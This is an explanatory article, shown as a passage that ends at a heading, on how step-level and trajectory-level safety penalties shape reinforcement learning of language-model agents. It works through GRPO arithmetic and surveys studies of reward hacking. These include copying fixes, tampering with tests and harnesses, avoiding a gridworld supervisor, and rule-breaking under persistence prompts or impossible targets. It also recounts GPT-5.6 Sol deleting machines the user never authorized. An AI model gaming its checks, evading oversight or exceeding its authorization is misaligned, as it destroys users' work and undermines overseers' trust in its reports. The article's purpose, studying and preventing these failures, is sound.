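# Step-level and trajectory-level safety penalties in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

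## What does it mean to penalize a step or a whole trajectory?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that repeatedly call software tools and read the results. A tool call can delete a file, send an email or spend money, so an agent can finish its task correctly and still do damage along the way.

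To discourage such damage, a designer can penalize it in two main ways. A step-level penalty applies only to the text of the offending call. A trajectory-level penalty is subtracted from the single score for the whole attempt, so every call in the attempt shares it, including the harmless ones. Choosing between them is a case of credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to a later reward or harm.

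### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that Codex, the company's coding agent, runs. The model reads text containing the user's request, then either writes a final reply or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and appends the output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and continues. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call.

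One pass through this loop is a step. *ToolSafe* (2026), a paper on catching unsafe calls, writes step $t$ as a pair of an action $a_t$ and an observation $o_t$. The action covers the model's reasoning and the call it plans, and the observation is whatever the environment returns. The trajectory, or episode, is everything the agent does and reads from the start of the task to its end, and a rollout is one trajectory that the model produces during training. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

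Agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a software-engineering benchmark, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (word fragments).

### How a reward changes the model

The simplest reward is success-only: 1 if the agent completed the task, 0 if it did not. To turn that number into a change in the model, the common methods use a policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model that chooses the actions). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the whole family to one line:

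$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The text so far is $s_t$, the action $a_t$ is what the model writes next, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to writing it. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would make $a_t$ more likely after $s_t$. $\Psi_t$ is a number that scores the action. The update moves the weights in that direction if $\Psi_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The larger the absolute value of $\Psi_t$, the larger the update.

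The designer can give feedback on an action only through $\Psi_t$. A penalty lowers $\Psi_t$ for some tokens, and the dispute between step-level and trajectory-level penalties is about which tokens those should be.

Training directly reinforces or discourages only the text the model writes. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's choices and the environment's responses. The response probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability. In practice, a mask in the training code excludes tool output from the sum of log-probabilities. For example, a directory listing from the terminal affects what the model writes next, but training neither reinforces nor discourages the listing itself.

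The raw reward would make a poor $\Psi_t$. A failed rollout with reward 0 would produce no update at all, and the updates would swing widely from one small batch of rollouts to the next. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and the difference is the advantage: how much better or worse than the baseline the action scored. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets its baseline cheaply. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task, scores each one, and takes the group's average as the baseline:

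$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

It then uses $A_i$ as the score for every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

The original version of GRPO also divides $A_i$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued against this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because it gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every one fails, since their rewards have a small standard deviation. They also objected to averaging over the length of a response, which makes each token's update weaker in long failures than in short ones. Safety penalties are a further reason to leave out the division by the standard deviation. A penalty changes the spread of rewards in the group, so the division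 would also rescale the credit for finishing the task, and this would be hard to distinguish from the penalty's direct effect.

With or without the division, giving every token the same value is crude. Zhang notes that it works tolerably for short trajectories but gets worse as they lengthen, because a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

### Four rollouts of one task

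Suppose a software build fails because the disk is full, and the user asks an agent to free enough space for the build to pass. The one safety rule is that the agent must check what a directory contains before deleting it. During training, the model produces four rollouts of this task, each ten calls long.

In rollout A, the agent lists the contents of a large directory at call 3, deletes only files it has identified as temporary, and the build passes. In rollout B, the agent deletes the whole directory at call 3 without looking inside, and the build also passes. In rollout C, the agent is as careful as in A but frees too little space for the build to pass. In rollout D, the agent makes the same deletion at call 3 as in B, but the build fails. The average success-only reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, which gives the following advantages.

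| Rollout | Call 3 | Build | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | checks the directory | passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | deletes it unchecked | passes | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | checks the directory | fails | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | deletes it unchecked | fails | 0 | −0.5 |

Training reinforces A's care and B's deletion equally, and it discourages C's care and D's deletion equally. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, would double all four numbers without changing this pattern.

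If the model saw the same text at call 3 in B and D, the push toward the deletion in B and the push away from it in D cancel, and the same goes for the check in A and C. The group in the table therefore pushes the model neither toward following the safety rule nor toward breaking it. The model drifts toward deletion only when deletions go along with success more often than checks do, which may well happen when checking uses up calls and deleting frees space quickly.

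The scenario resembles a problem developers have met in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a plain instruction such as "clean the folder" can conceal commands that destroy data. OpenAI had observed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they worked. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the rollout, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. This reward for preserving the user's work is added to any reward for the task itself, so it distinguishes A from B in the example.

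### What to judge, when to judge it, and which tokens pay

Descriptions of safety methods often use "step-level" loosely, for any method that looks at single calls. This usage conflates three design choices that can vary independently: what the judge examines (one call or the entire episode), when it gives its verdict (during the episode or after it ends), and which tokens receive the penalty.

Step-level and trajectory-level judgments differ in timing. *ToolSafe* defines its safety check as a function of the planned call, the history up to that point, the user's request and, where available, the tool's description. The check returns a label before the call runs, so a check like this could stop the deletion in rollout B, whereas a judge who reads the finished transcript would be too late. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on training monitors to intervene in time, makes the same distinction between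 judges of completed trajectories and guardrails that inspect candidate actions. The later judge has one advantage, which is that the consequences of the call may be visible by then.

The timing of the verdict makes little difference to training. GRPO cannot compute a group average until every rollout in the group has its reward, so even a verdict issued at call 3 cannot affect the weights until all four rollouts finish. A judge who waits until the end can still go through the transcript call by call.

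A penalty's effect on the weights depends on which tokens receive it. Plain GRPO applies it across the whole rollout, while a strict step-level penalty applies only to the offending call. *DeepSeekMath* describes an intermediate method for mathematical reasoning, in which a reward model scores each step of a finished solution and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. Normalization aside, a bad score at call 3 of rollout B would then lower the advantage of calls 1, 2 and 3 but not of calls 4 to 10. The rationale is that calls 1 and 2 may have led to the deletion, while calls made after it cannot have caused it.

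A system can therefore inspect every call and still assign one reward per trajectory. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this. For each training task, a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool, whether the arguments it passed were safe, and whether the final response was acceptable. Programs check nearly all of these, and a model acting as judge decides only whether the agent refused. *RUBAS* uses the results to score tool use, arguments, response and helpfulness, then takes a weighted average of the four scores. GRPO computes an advantage from this average and applies it to the whole trajectory. A program may identify exactly which call broke a criterion, but the average does not preserve that information.

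The method still worked well. On Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the average risk score across four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while function-calling accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. With a cruder rule-based reward, the risk score was 24.2%, so richer inspection seems to help even when the reward applies to the whole trajectory. But Loye and colleagues capped each training conversation at four turns, where a shared reward can penalize few harmless calls, so the result is weak evidence about 64-turn episodes. None of their four baselines penalized individual calls, either.

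*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) goes further toward judging whole episodes. It argues that a single score tends to obscure when an agent went wrong. An agent that refuses a planted malicious instruction at once may reach a similar end state to one that follows it for a while, opens a sensitive page and then backs out. The paper therefore has a judge model compare two complete trajectories and decide which is safer and more appropriate. A rollout's reward is the number of comparisons it wins within its group, with half a point for a tie. The judge can take the timing of the unsafe act into account, but the reward is still one number per trajectory, so the update does not single out the step where the agent went wrong.

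### Origins in mathematics

The distinction between judging steps and judging results entered language-model training through work on school mathematics, where the two are called process supervision and outcome supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on grade-school word problems. Outcome-based training used only the final answer, while process-based training supervised the reasoning, using worked solutions written by people and human labels on individual steps.

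Outcome-based and process-based training had similar final-answer error rates, 16.6% and 14.8%, when a reward model picked among candidate solutions. They differed more in trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained at least one mistake. Like rollout B, these solutions reached the right result but included a bad step. The lowest trace error was 12.4% for models that learned directly from final-answer correctness and 3.8% for the process-based methods in that comparison. These figures are noisy. The 12.4% is the midpoint between 2.1%, if both human raters must agree on an error, and 22.8%, if one is enough.

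A reward model trained only on final-answer labels can come close to judging individual steps. When Uesato and colleagues trained one, its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, and reinforcement learning against it reduced trace error to 5.5%. They cautioned that this might be specific to their dataset.

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on single steps. When used to choose among many candidate solutions, the process-supervised reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, clearly outperforming the outcome-supervised model. The paper attributed part of the benefit to the fact that process supervision shows where the mistake in a wrong solution is, while outcome supervision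 shows only that there is one.

Lightman and colleagues trained only the judge and deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so people overstate this work when they cite it, as they sometimes do, as evidence for step-level rewards in reinforcement learning. To rank solutions, they also multiplied the step probabilities into one score per solution. The judge therefore examined individual steps to grade a whole solution, much as in the checklist system for agents.

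Mathematics also differs from tool use in that an early error in a proof usually invalidates the steps that follow. Uesato and colleagues therefore labeled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. In tool use, later calls can still be sound after an early error, as calls 4 to 10 may be after the deletion in rollout B.

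## Why does rewarding only task success favor risky shortcuts?

In the disk-space example, rewarding only success neither encouraged nor discouraged deleting a directory without checking it, because the build passed equally often either way. But checking a directory takes calls, and an agent that skips the check has more calls left for the work that earns reward. Once skipping raises the pass rate even slightly, training starts to favor it, however much damage it might do.

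### The shortcut inequality

Take a point in a task where the model can choose between a shortcut and a careful route. It takes the shortcut with probability $q$. The task's check, such as a build or a set of tests, passes with probability $p_s$ after the shortcut and $p_c$ after the careful route. With a success-only reward, the average reward is

$$J = q\,p_s + (1-q)\,p_c$$

In a large GRPO group the baseline is close to $J$, so a rollout that takes the shortcut has an expected advantage of

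$$p_s - J = (1-q)(p_s - p_c)$$

and a careful rollout has an expected advantage of $-q(p_s - p_c)$. Training therefore makes the shortcut more likely whenever

$$p_s > p_c$$

The risk appears nowhere in this inequality. To bring it in, suppose that the shortcut does damage with probability $d$, that the damage costs the user as much as $H$ completed tasks are worth, and that the careful route does no damage. The user gains from the shortcut only if $p_s - dH > p_c$. Training works against the user whenever

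$$0 < p_s - p_c < dH$$

Suppose a build passes 80% of the time when the agent deletes without checking and 60% when it checks first. One unchecked deletion in 200 destroys data that the user values as much as 100 passing builds. The shortcut is then worth 0.8 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.3 to the user, half as much as the careful route's 0.6. But training that rewards only passing builds favors the shortcut. If the model starts out taking the shortcut in 10% of rollouts, the average reward is 0.62, so the shortcut has an advantage of +0.18 and the careful route −0.02. As the shortcut becomes more common, the developer would see the average reward rise steadily toward 0.8, but the finished agent would destroy valuable data about five times in every 1,000 tasks.

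Rare damage is also hard to catch during training. At the starting rate, a destructive deletion occurs about once in 2,000 rollouts. Subtracting 100 from the reward whenever data is lost would, on average, be enough to remove the shortcut's advantage. But until such a rollout occurs, every update still favors the shortcut. Penalizing every unchecked deletion, whether or not it loses data, provides a training signal each time the model takes the shortcut.

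How strongly training shifts the model toward or away from the shortcut also depends on how often the model tries each route. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the shortcut is $q(1-q)(p_s - p_c)$, which is zero when $q$ is 0 or 1. A model that always takes the same route, whether the shortcut or the careful one, therefore cannot learn that the other succeeds more often.

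This arithmetic doesn't show how much of real agents' risky behavior comes from the reward. A prompt that urges an agent on can lead to the same act, as can a mistake. To show that the reward is responsible, an experiment has to change only the reward, or at least compare the same model before and after training.

### Copied fixes in coding tasks

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, contains a comparison of this kind. The team trains coding agents on tasks built from real changes to GitHub projects. The environment restores a project to its state before a fix, the agent has to repair it, and tests decide the reward. Because the tests examine only the final code, they cannot distinguish a fix the agent worked out from one it copied.

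To close the obvious loopholes, the team had already removed later changes from each project's history, since they might contain the fix, and cut off network access where the task did not need it. An automated review then searched the trajectories of Qwen-Turbo, an internal model, for seven suspect behaviors. Qwen-Turbo passed 59.99% of the time overall.

| Behavior | Share of trajectories | Pass rate | Difference from overall rate (points) |
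|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving solution artifacts | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Mining the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |

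The only behaviors associated with a higher pass rate were retrieving solution artifacts (such as the original fix or a page that displays it) and looking up fixes elsewhere. *The Verification Horizon* takes this as a sign that the hardening had removed the benefit of the other five behaviors.

The table only approximates $p_s - p_c$, because its figures pool different tasks, while GRPO compares rollouts of the same task. An agent may tamper with tests mainly when a task is too hard for it, in which case the low pass rate reflects the task's difficulty rather than the effect of tampering. The pass rate for retrieval may be inflated if original fixes are easiest to find for easy tasks. If the 12-point difference did hold within tasks, the rarity of retrieval would offer little protection, because the advantage per rollout, $(1-q)(p_s - p_c)$, is largest when $q$ is small.

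The better evidence comes from training with and without a penalty. The team built a monitor that reads the record of each finished trajectory, including its commands, network accesses and edited files, and looks for patterns such as searching for the original fix. When it finds a match, it applies a penalty at the level of tokens, so the penalty need not cover the whole trajectory. After each training interval, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of rollouts, mainly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new recurring trick to the patterns.

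Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising during training while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. When the team counted those passes as failures, the pass rate fell sharply late in the run. The monitored run had no such drop. Since the two conditions differed in whether shortcuts were penalized, this is good evidence that rewarding task success without penalizing shortcuts lets them spread.

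In the final results, the hack rate is the share of trajectories that trigger the monitor, whether or not they pass the tests. The clean resolved rate is the share that pass without triggering it. The last column below counts all passes, including those that trigger the monitor, which gives the score based on the tests alone.

| Benchmark | Hack rate | Clean resolved | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
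| SWE-Bench Verified | 51.49% → 2.13% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 31.19% → 1.59% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30.60% → 0.20% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 37.76% → 1.31% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the unmonitored model by nearly 8 points.

The same monitor supplies the penalty and scores the results, which weakens these numbers. A model that learned to copy fixes in a way that matched none of the monitor's patterns would count as clean, so some of the 20-point gain in clean resolutions could be copying that the monitor missed. The regular search for new tricks makes this less likely, but a separate judge, or people reading a sample of the clean passes, would be more convincing. The baseline had no penalty of any kind, so the result is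 not evidence that token-level penalties work better than trajectory-level ones.

### Gridworlds with a hidden score

The monitor's double role matters less when there is a trustworthy measure of what the designer wanted, as in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small puzzles from 2017. An agent moves around a grid and collects a visible reward, while a hidden score records how well it met the designers' real goal. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the puzzles into text and used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, on the visible reward alone.

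In the puzzle Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score includes that penalty whether or not a supervisor is present. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum on both measures, with no gap between them. After training on the visible reward, the 14-billion-parameter model earned a visible reward of about +40 and a hidden score of about +25. Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about +25 and a hidden score of about +10. This is the clearest causal evidence available that training on the visible reward produces the gap.

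Boat Race is more surprising because the shortcut earned less visible reward than the intended behavior. The agent should drive laps around a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models instead shuttled back and forth over a single arrow, for a visible reward of about +22 and a hidden score near 0. Full laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50, but the models never produced one for training to reinforce. In the inequality, $p_s$ therefore only has to exceed the reward from whatever else the model tries.

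Çağatan and Zhao then tested whether finer credit assignment would help by replacing GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that gives individual steps their own advantages by comparing the actions different rollouts took from the same state. On the two puzzles they tested, the models learned the same behavior as before. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A bonus for randomness in the model's choices changed nothing, and at ten times the strength it reduced the model's output to nonsense.

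The GiGPO result is not evidence against step-level penalties. GiGPO redistributes credit for a reward that does not account for harm, and no redistribution can correct that omission. A step-level penalty would change the reward itself, which Çağatan and Zhao did not try.

In another two of their puzzles, the visible reward is also the safety measure, so there is no hidden score. In one, where the layout changes after training, models of every size improved. In the other, where the model has to reach a goal on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Each move loses a point, and drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering for a long time. A reward that matches the designer's goal can thus still teach dangerous behavior if the model doesn't find a better strategy.

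These are toy environments, and the prompts deliberately left out both the goal and the safety rule, so part of the gap may come from the models not knowing what they were supposed to do. When Çağatan and Zhao told a much larger model, which had not been trained on the task, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, about half of the maximum. They also had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race before the models had fully converged.

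Evidence from large commercial training runs is less controlled. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which followed a security incident during an evaluation, OpenAI searched models' reasoning from past training runs for cheating. It found that cheating grew over these runs, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in version history. During one of the runs, the model also increasingly probed systems outside the task. In the examples OpenAI gives, the behavior earned positive reward, which reinforced it.

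This is what the inequality predicts. But a model that becomes more capable during training will also find more shortcuts, and OpenAI reports no second run with a different reward for comparison. The company adds that developers often want agents to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to separate these from unwanted shortcuts during training.

### Persistence and impossible targets

Under a success-only reward, an agent that stops and reports that it cannot finish within the rules earns 0, the same as an agent that fails through incompetence. If no permitted route passes the check, then $p_c = 0$, and any shortcut that ever works satisfies the inequality. Training on such tasks would teach the model never to give up. OpenAI says persistence is crucial for complex work but can also amplify misalignment. It reports that its models often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer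 they worked on a task.

A prompt can have a similar effect on a model without changing its weights. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models three operations tasks that no agent could complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit, which meant deleting records under a legal hold. In another, it had to deploy software before the release manager had issued the approval token. In all three, the safe choice was to stop and report.

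Violations rose from 29.2% of episodes under an ordinary agent framework to 58.3% with an added instruction to see the task through and a reminder, up to six times, whenever the agent tried to stop early. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the only commercial model, the rate rose from 0% to 27.1%. Programs scored the final state of the files and databases, so the result does not depend on a model's judgment. The ordinary framework already included instructions to keep working, so even the 29.2% rate reflects some pressure to finish.

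Developers have a reason to use persistence prompts, since they can improve task success. On a separate set of hard optimization problems, agents submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of episodes with the prompt and 60.0% without it. Supervision reversed much of the increase in rule-breaking. Under the persistence prompt, the three open-weight models broke the rule in 68.8% of episodes when they worked alone, but in 41.7% when a simulated user regularly asked them to justify their last action.

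Lee and colleagues do not claim that prompted persistence is the same as trained persistence. But if a few sentences in a prompt can double the violation rate, then a violation by a deployed agent is weak evidence about its training reward until someone has checked its prompt.

A demanding target can have the same effect as a persistence prompt. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) put eight models into simulated economic roles such as portfolio manager and wage setter. Even when nobody asked the models to break a rule, 10.1% to 29.5% of their actions broke one, depending on the model. All eight refused when a user explicitly asked for a trade above the legal position limit, but two of them exceeded that limit more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target to meet.

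A longer version of the test ran for 30 periods, with a target that rose every ten periods in one arm and stayed fixed in the other. In portfolio management, all the models complied for the first ten periods. Once the target exceeded what legal trades could achieve, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. In wage setting, the final cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan, and five of the eight models paid the illegal wage at least some of the time. The agents with a fixed target never broke the rule in either role.

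This design shows that the target caused the violations, but not that a training reward did, because both arms used the same models. Something in the weights makes these models favor a target over a rule. Success-only training is a plausible source, and so is the text that models learn from before any reinforcement learning, which includes many examples of people taking shortcuts to meet a quota.

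In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) distinguish such cases from reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in its objective. They describe an agent under pressure as one that understands clear rules but has no permitted way left to reach its goal. The distinction is useful for interpreting evaluations, but it doesn't hold in training. If a developer includes tasks that can't be completed within the rules and rewards only success, the agent can earn reward on those tasks only by breaking a rule, however clearly the prompt states it.

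Jiang and Tang also describe reward hacking as typically blind, whereas they say agents under pressure knowingly override a rule and then rationalize it. That contrast looks too sharp, because OpenAI found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive automated graders about how they had reached an answer.

Some violations may involve no trade-off. When Jiang and Tang stretched a travel-planning task beyond fifty steps, or made the tools fail at random, agents met fewer of the user's requirements. Jiang and Tang attribute this to pressure, but forgetting would explain it equally well. An agent that has lost track of a budget limit from forty steps earlier will overspend without gaining anything.

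### Overreach and error in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes violations in the company's own everyday coding. OpenAI grades misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has not observed any severity 4 actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version.

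OpenAI compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by having each model continue the openings of real internal coding sessions while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor graded the final turn. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though both rates were low. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase.

Both models continued the same sessions, so a difference in prompts cannot explain the increase. The cause must be a difference between the models, but they differ in far more than their training reward. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause. It also notes that system prompts emphasizing persistence can strengthen the effect, which is consistent with what Lee and colleagues measured. The comparison suggests that training, in a broad sense, contributed to the increase, but it does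 not establish what role the reward played.

The system card describes an internal case in which a user authorized Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed active processes and removed working directories by force. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone. Sol did this even though OpenAI had trained it to avoid overwriting users' data.

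This is overreach because the commands did what the model had planned, but the plan went beyond what the user had allowed. The shortcut inequality fits the case well, since stopping to ask would have left the cleanup unfinished. But nobody has shown that substitutions like this one earned reward during training.

The file deletions that users reported in July 2026 were, at least in part, a different kind of failure. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team. On most systems programmers use, the $HOME variable holds the location of the user's personal files. In a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 tried to point this variable at a temporary directory but deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake." This happened most often when users had given the agent full access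 to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* links these deletions to the system card's warnings about destructive workarounds. On Sottiaux's account, the link is weak, because the model was trying to set up a temporary directory, a routine step, and the deletion brought it no closer to finishing the task. An error like this doesn't help the model earn a success-only reward, so it is not evidence that the reward favored it. At most, the reward failed to train it away. In a disposable training environment, the agent isn't penalized for wiping a home directory unless the tests need a file that was in it.

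Sottiaux's explanation may not cover every case. According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, developers had also seen the model delete entire production databases, which are not normally stored in a home directory.

At least one reported incident combined overreach with error. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the developer Joey Kudish says the model finished its task correctly and then began a cleanup that Kudish had not requested. The model passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent working under it, which started deleting files from Kudish's home directory. The damage required both the overreach of starting the cleanup and the error in the path. A penalty for deleting files outside the task would have applied whether the cause was overreach or error, because it depends on the call and not on why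 the model made it.

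## What does a penalty on the whole trajectory teach?

The simplest trajectory-level penalty subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of any rollout in which the agent broke a rule:

$$R = \text{success} - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{any violation}]$$

Success is 1 or 0, and the last factor is 1 if the rollout contains at least one violation and 0 if it contains none. In the disk-space example, B and D contain an unchecked deletion. With λ = 0.5, the group's average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which gives these advantages:

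| Rollout | Call 3 | Build | Reward | Advantage of every token | For any λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | checks the directory | passes | 1 | +0.75 | 0.5 + λ/2 |
| B | deletes it unchecked | passes | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 − λ/2 |
| C | checks the directory | fails | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 + λ/2 |
| D | deletes it unchecked | fails | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 − λ/2 |

Training now reinforces A three times as strongly as B, but it still reinforces every token of B, including the deletion, and still discourages C, which followed the rule and failed. The advantages of B and C both reach zero at λ = 1. With a larger penalty, training discourages B and reinforces C. Ranking C above B is right if the deletion might destroy someone's only copy of their work, and probably wrong if the rule is only about tidiness.

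### Noise and bias in shared credit

The model can learn to avoid the deletion even though B's advantage is positive. If the model saw the same text at call 3 in B and D, the two pushes on the deletion add up to 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, or −λ in general. The pushes on the check in A and C add up to +λ. The success terms cancel because deletions and checks succeed equally often here, so any positive λ moves the model away from deleting and toward checking on average.

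If unchecked deletions succeed more often, λ has to exceed the difference in success rates, because by the shortcut inequality, training favors the shortcut on average only when $p_s - p_c > \lambda$. In the earlier case, where the build passed 80% of the time after an unchecked deletion and 60% after a check, any λ above 0.2 would be enough. A penalty can therefore teach the rule on average even if it is too small to give every successful violation a negative advantage.

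A single group can still push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the next four rollouts are one like A, one like B and two like C. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.375. The deletion gets an advantage of +0.125, while the advantages of the three checks add up to 0.625 − 0.375 − 0.375 = −0.125. This group pushes the model toward deleting because the only careless rollout happened to succeed and two of the three careful ones happened to fail. Such accidents are noise rather than bias, because they average out over many groups.

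Most of the blame that falls on harmless calls also averages out. The advantage of each of B's nine other calls drops from +0.5 to +0.25, just as the deletion's does. But if the agent runs the build with the same command at the end of all four rollouts, the pushes on that command are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, which sum to zero. For calls that occur only after a deletion, every possible continuation carries the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor one over another. In a single update it discourages whichever continuation the model sampled, but its average effect is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does no harm.

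Even with more data, a penalty on the whole trajectory will discourage harmless calls that make a later violation more likely. If the agent tends to delete carelessly whenever it opens a certain cluttered directory, the penalty will, on average, discourage opening that directory. This reduces violations, but the user may have needed the directory cleaned, and the designer wanted the agent to learn to check it before deleting anything.

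Research on ordinary task rewards has found many cases of this misdirected credit. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes tool-using models in which GRPO reinforces a failed tool call because the final summary is correct, much as the passing build reinforces B's deletion. GRPO also penalizes correct calls when the summary is wrong. *TAPO* (2026) estimates that, in agents that search for information, over half of failing trajectories contained useful tool calls that GRPO penalized, using a moderate threshold for counting a call as useful.

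That figure counts errors in individual rollouts. It suggests how much averaging is needed during training, but it does not show that the average signal is wrong. Long agent episodes rarely repeat the same text, so whether the errors cancel depends on the model generalizing between similar situations, and a training run may end before the noise averages out.

### One violation or several

The any-violation penalty has a gap that no amount of averaging would close. Once the agent has made one unchecked deletion, it has already lost λ, and further unchecked deletions cost it nothing. The obvious alternative is to charge for each violation:

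$$R = \text{success} - \lambda N$$

where $N$ is the number of violations in the rollout. In the disk-space example the two rewards agree, since B and D contain one violation each. If B had deleted three directories unchecked, its reward at λ = 0.5 would be 0.5 under the first formula and −0.5 under the second.

Some designs set the reward to zero after a violation instead of subtracting a penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is about teaching agents to follow norms, points out that this also makes two violations no worse than one, and that it would raise the score of an episode whose reward was already negative. The paper also cautions against subtracted penalties, because when rewards are unbounded, a large enough reward can always justify a violation. That objection applies less here because success is worth at most 1, so any λ above 1 ranks every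 violating rollout below every clean one.

Penalizing each violation by a fixed amount controls only the average number of violations per episode. Four episodes with one violation each receive the same total penalty as three clean episodes and one with four. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) measured the consequences in a simulated task with a rule against killing, comparing agents with closely matched average reward over about 2,400 episodes each. The agent trained with a fixed weight on violations killed twice in 12.1% of episodes and three or more times in 1.7%. An agent trained with a budget of one killing per episode killed twice in 0.4% of episodes and never more than twice. Such a budget depends on the episode's total, so a judge who looks at each call in isolation could not apply it.

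The choice also matters for measurement. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method exceeded its safety budget in 18.4% of episodes on a simulated robot task, and another did so in 35.6%. Both had the same average excess cost, about 2.2, because the first method's violations exceeded the budget by about 12 and the second's by about 6. Reporting only the share of episodes with a violation would make the first method look about twice as safe.

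Neither experiment involved a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of agent. A reasonable compromise might be a large penalty for the first violation and a smaller one for each that follows, so that every further violation still lowers the agent's total reward.

### Groups in which every rollout breaks the rule

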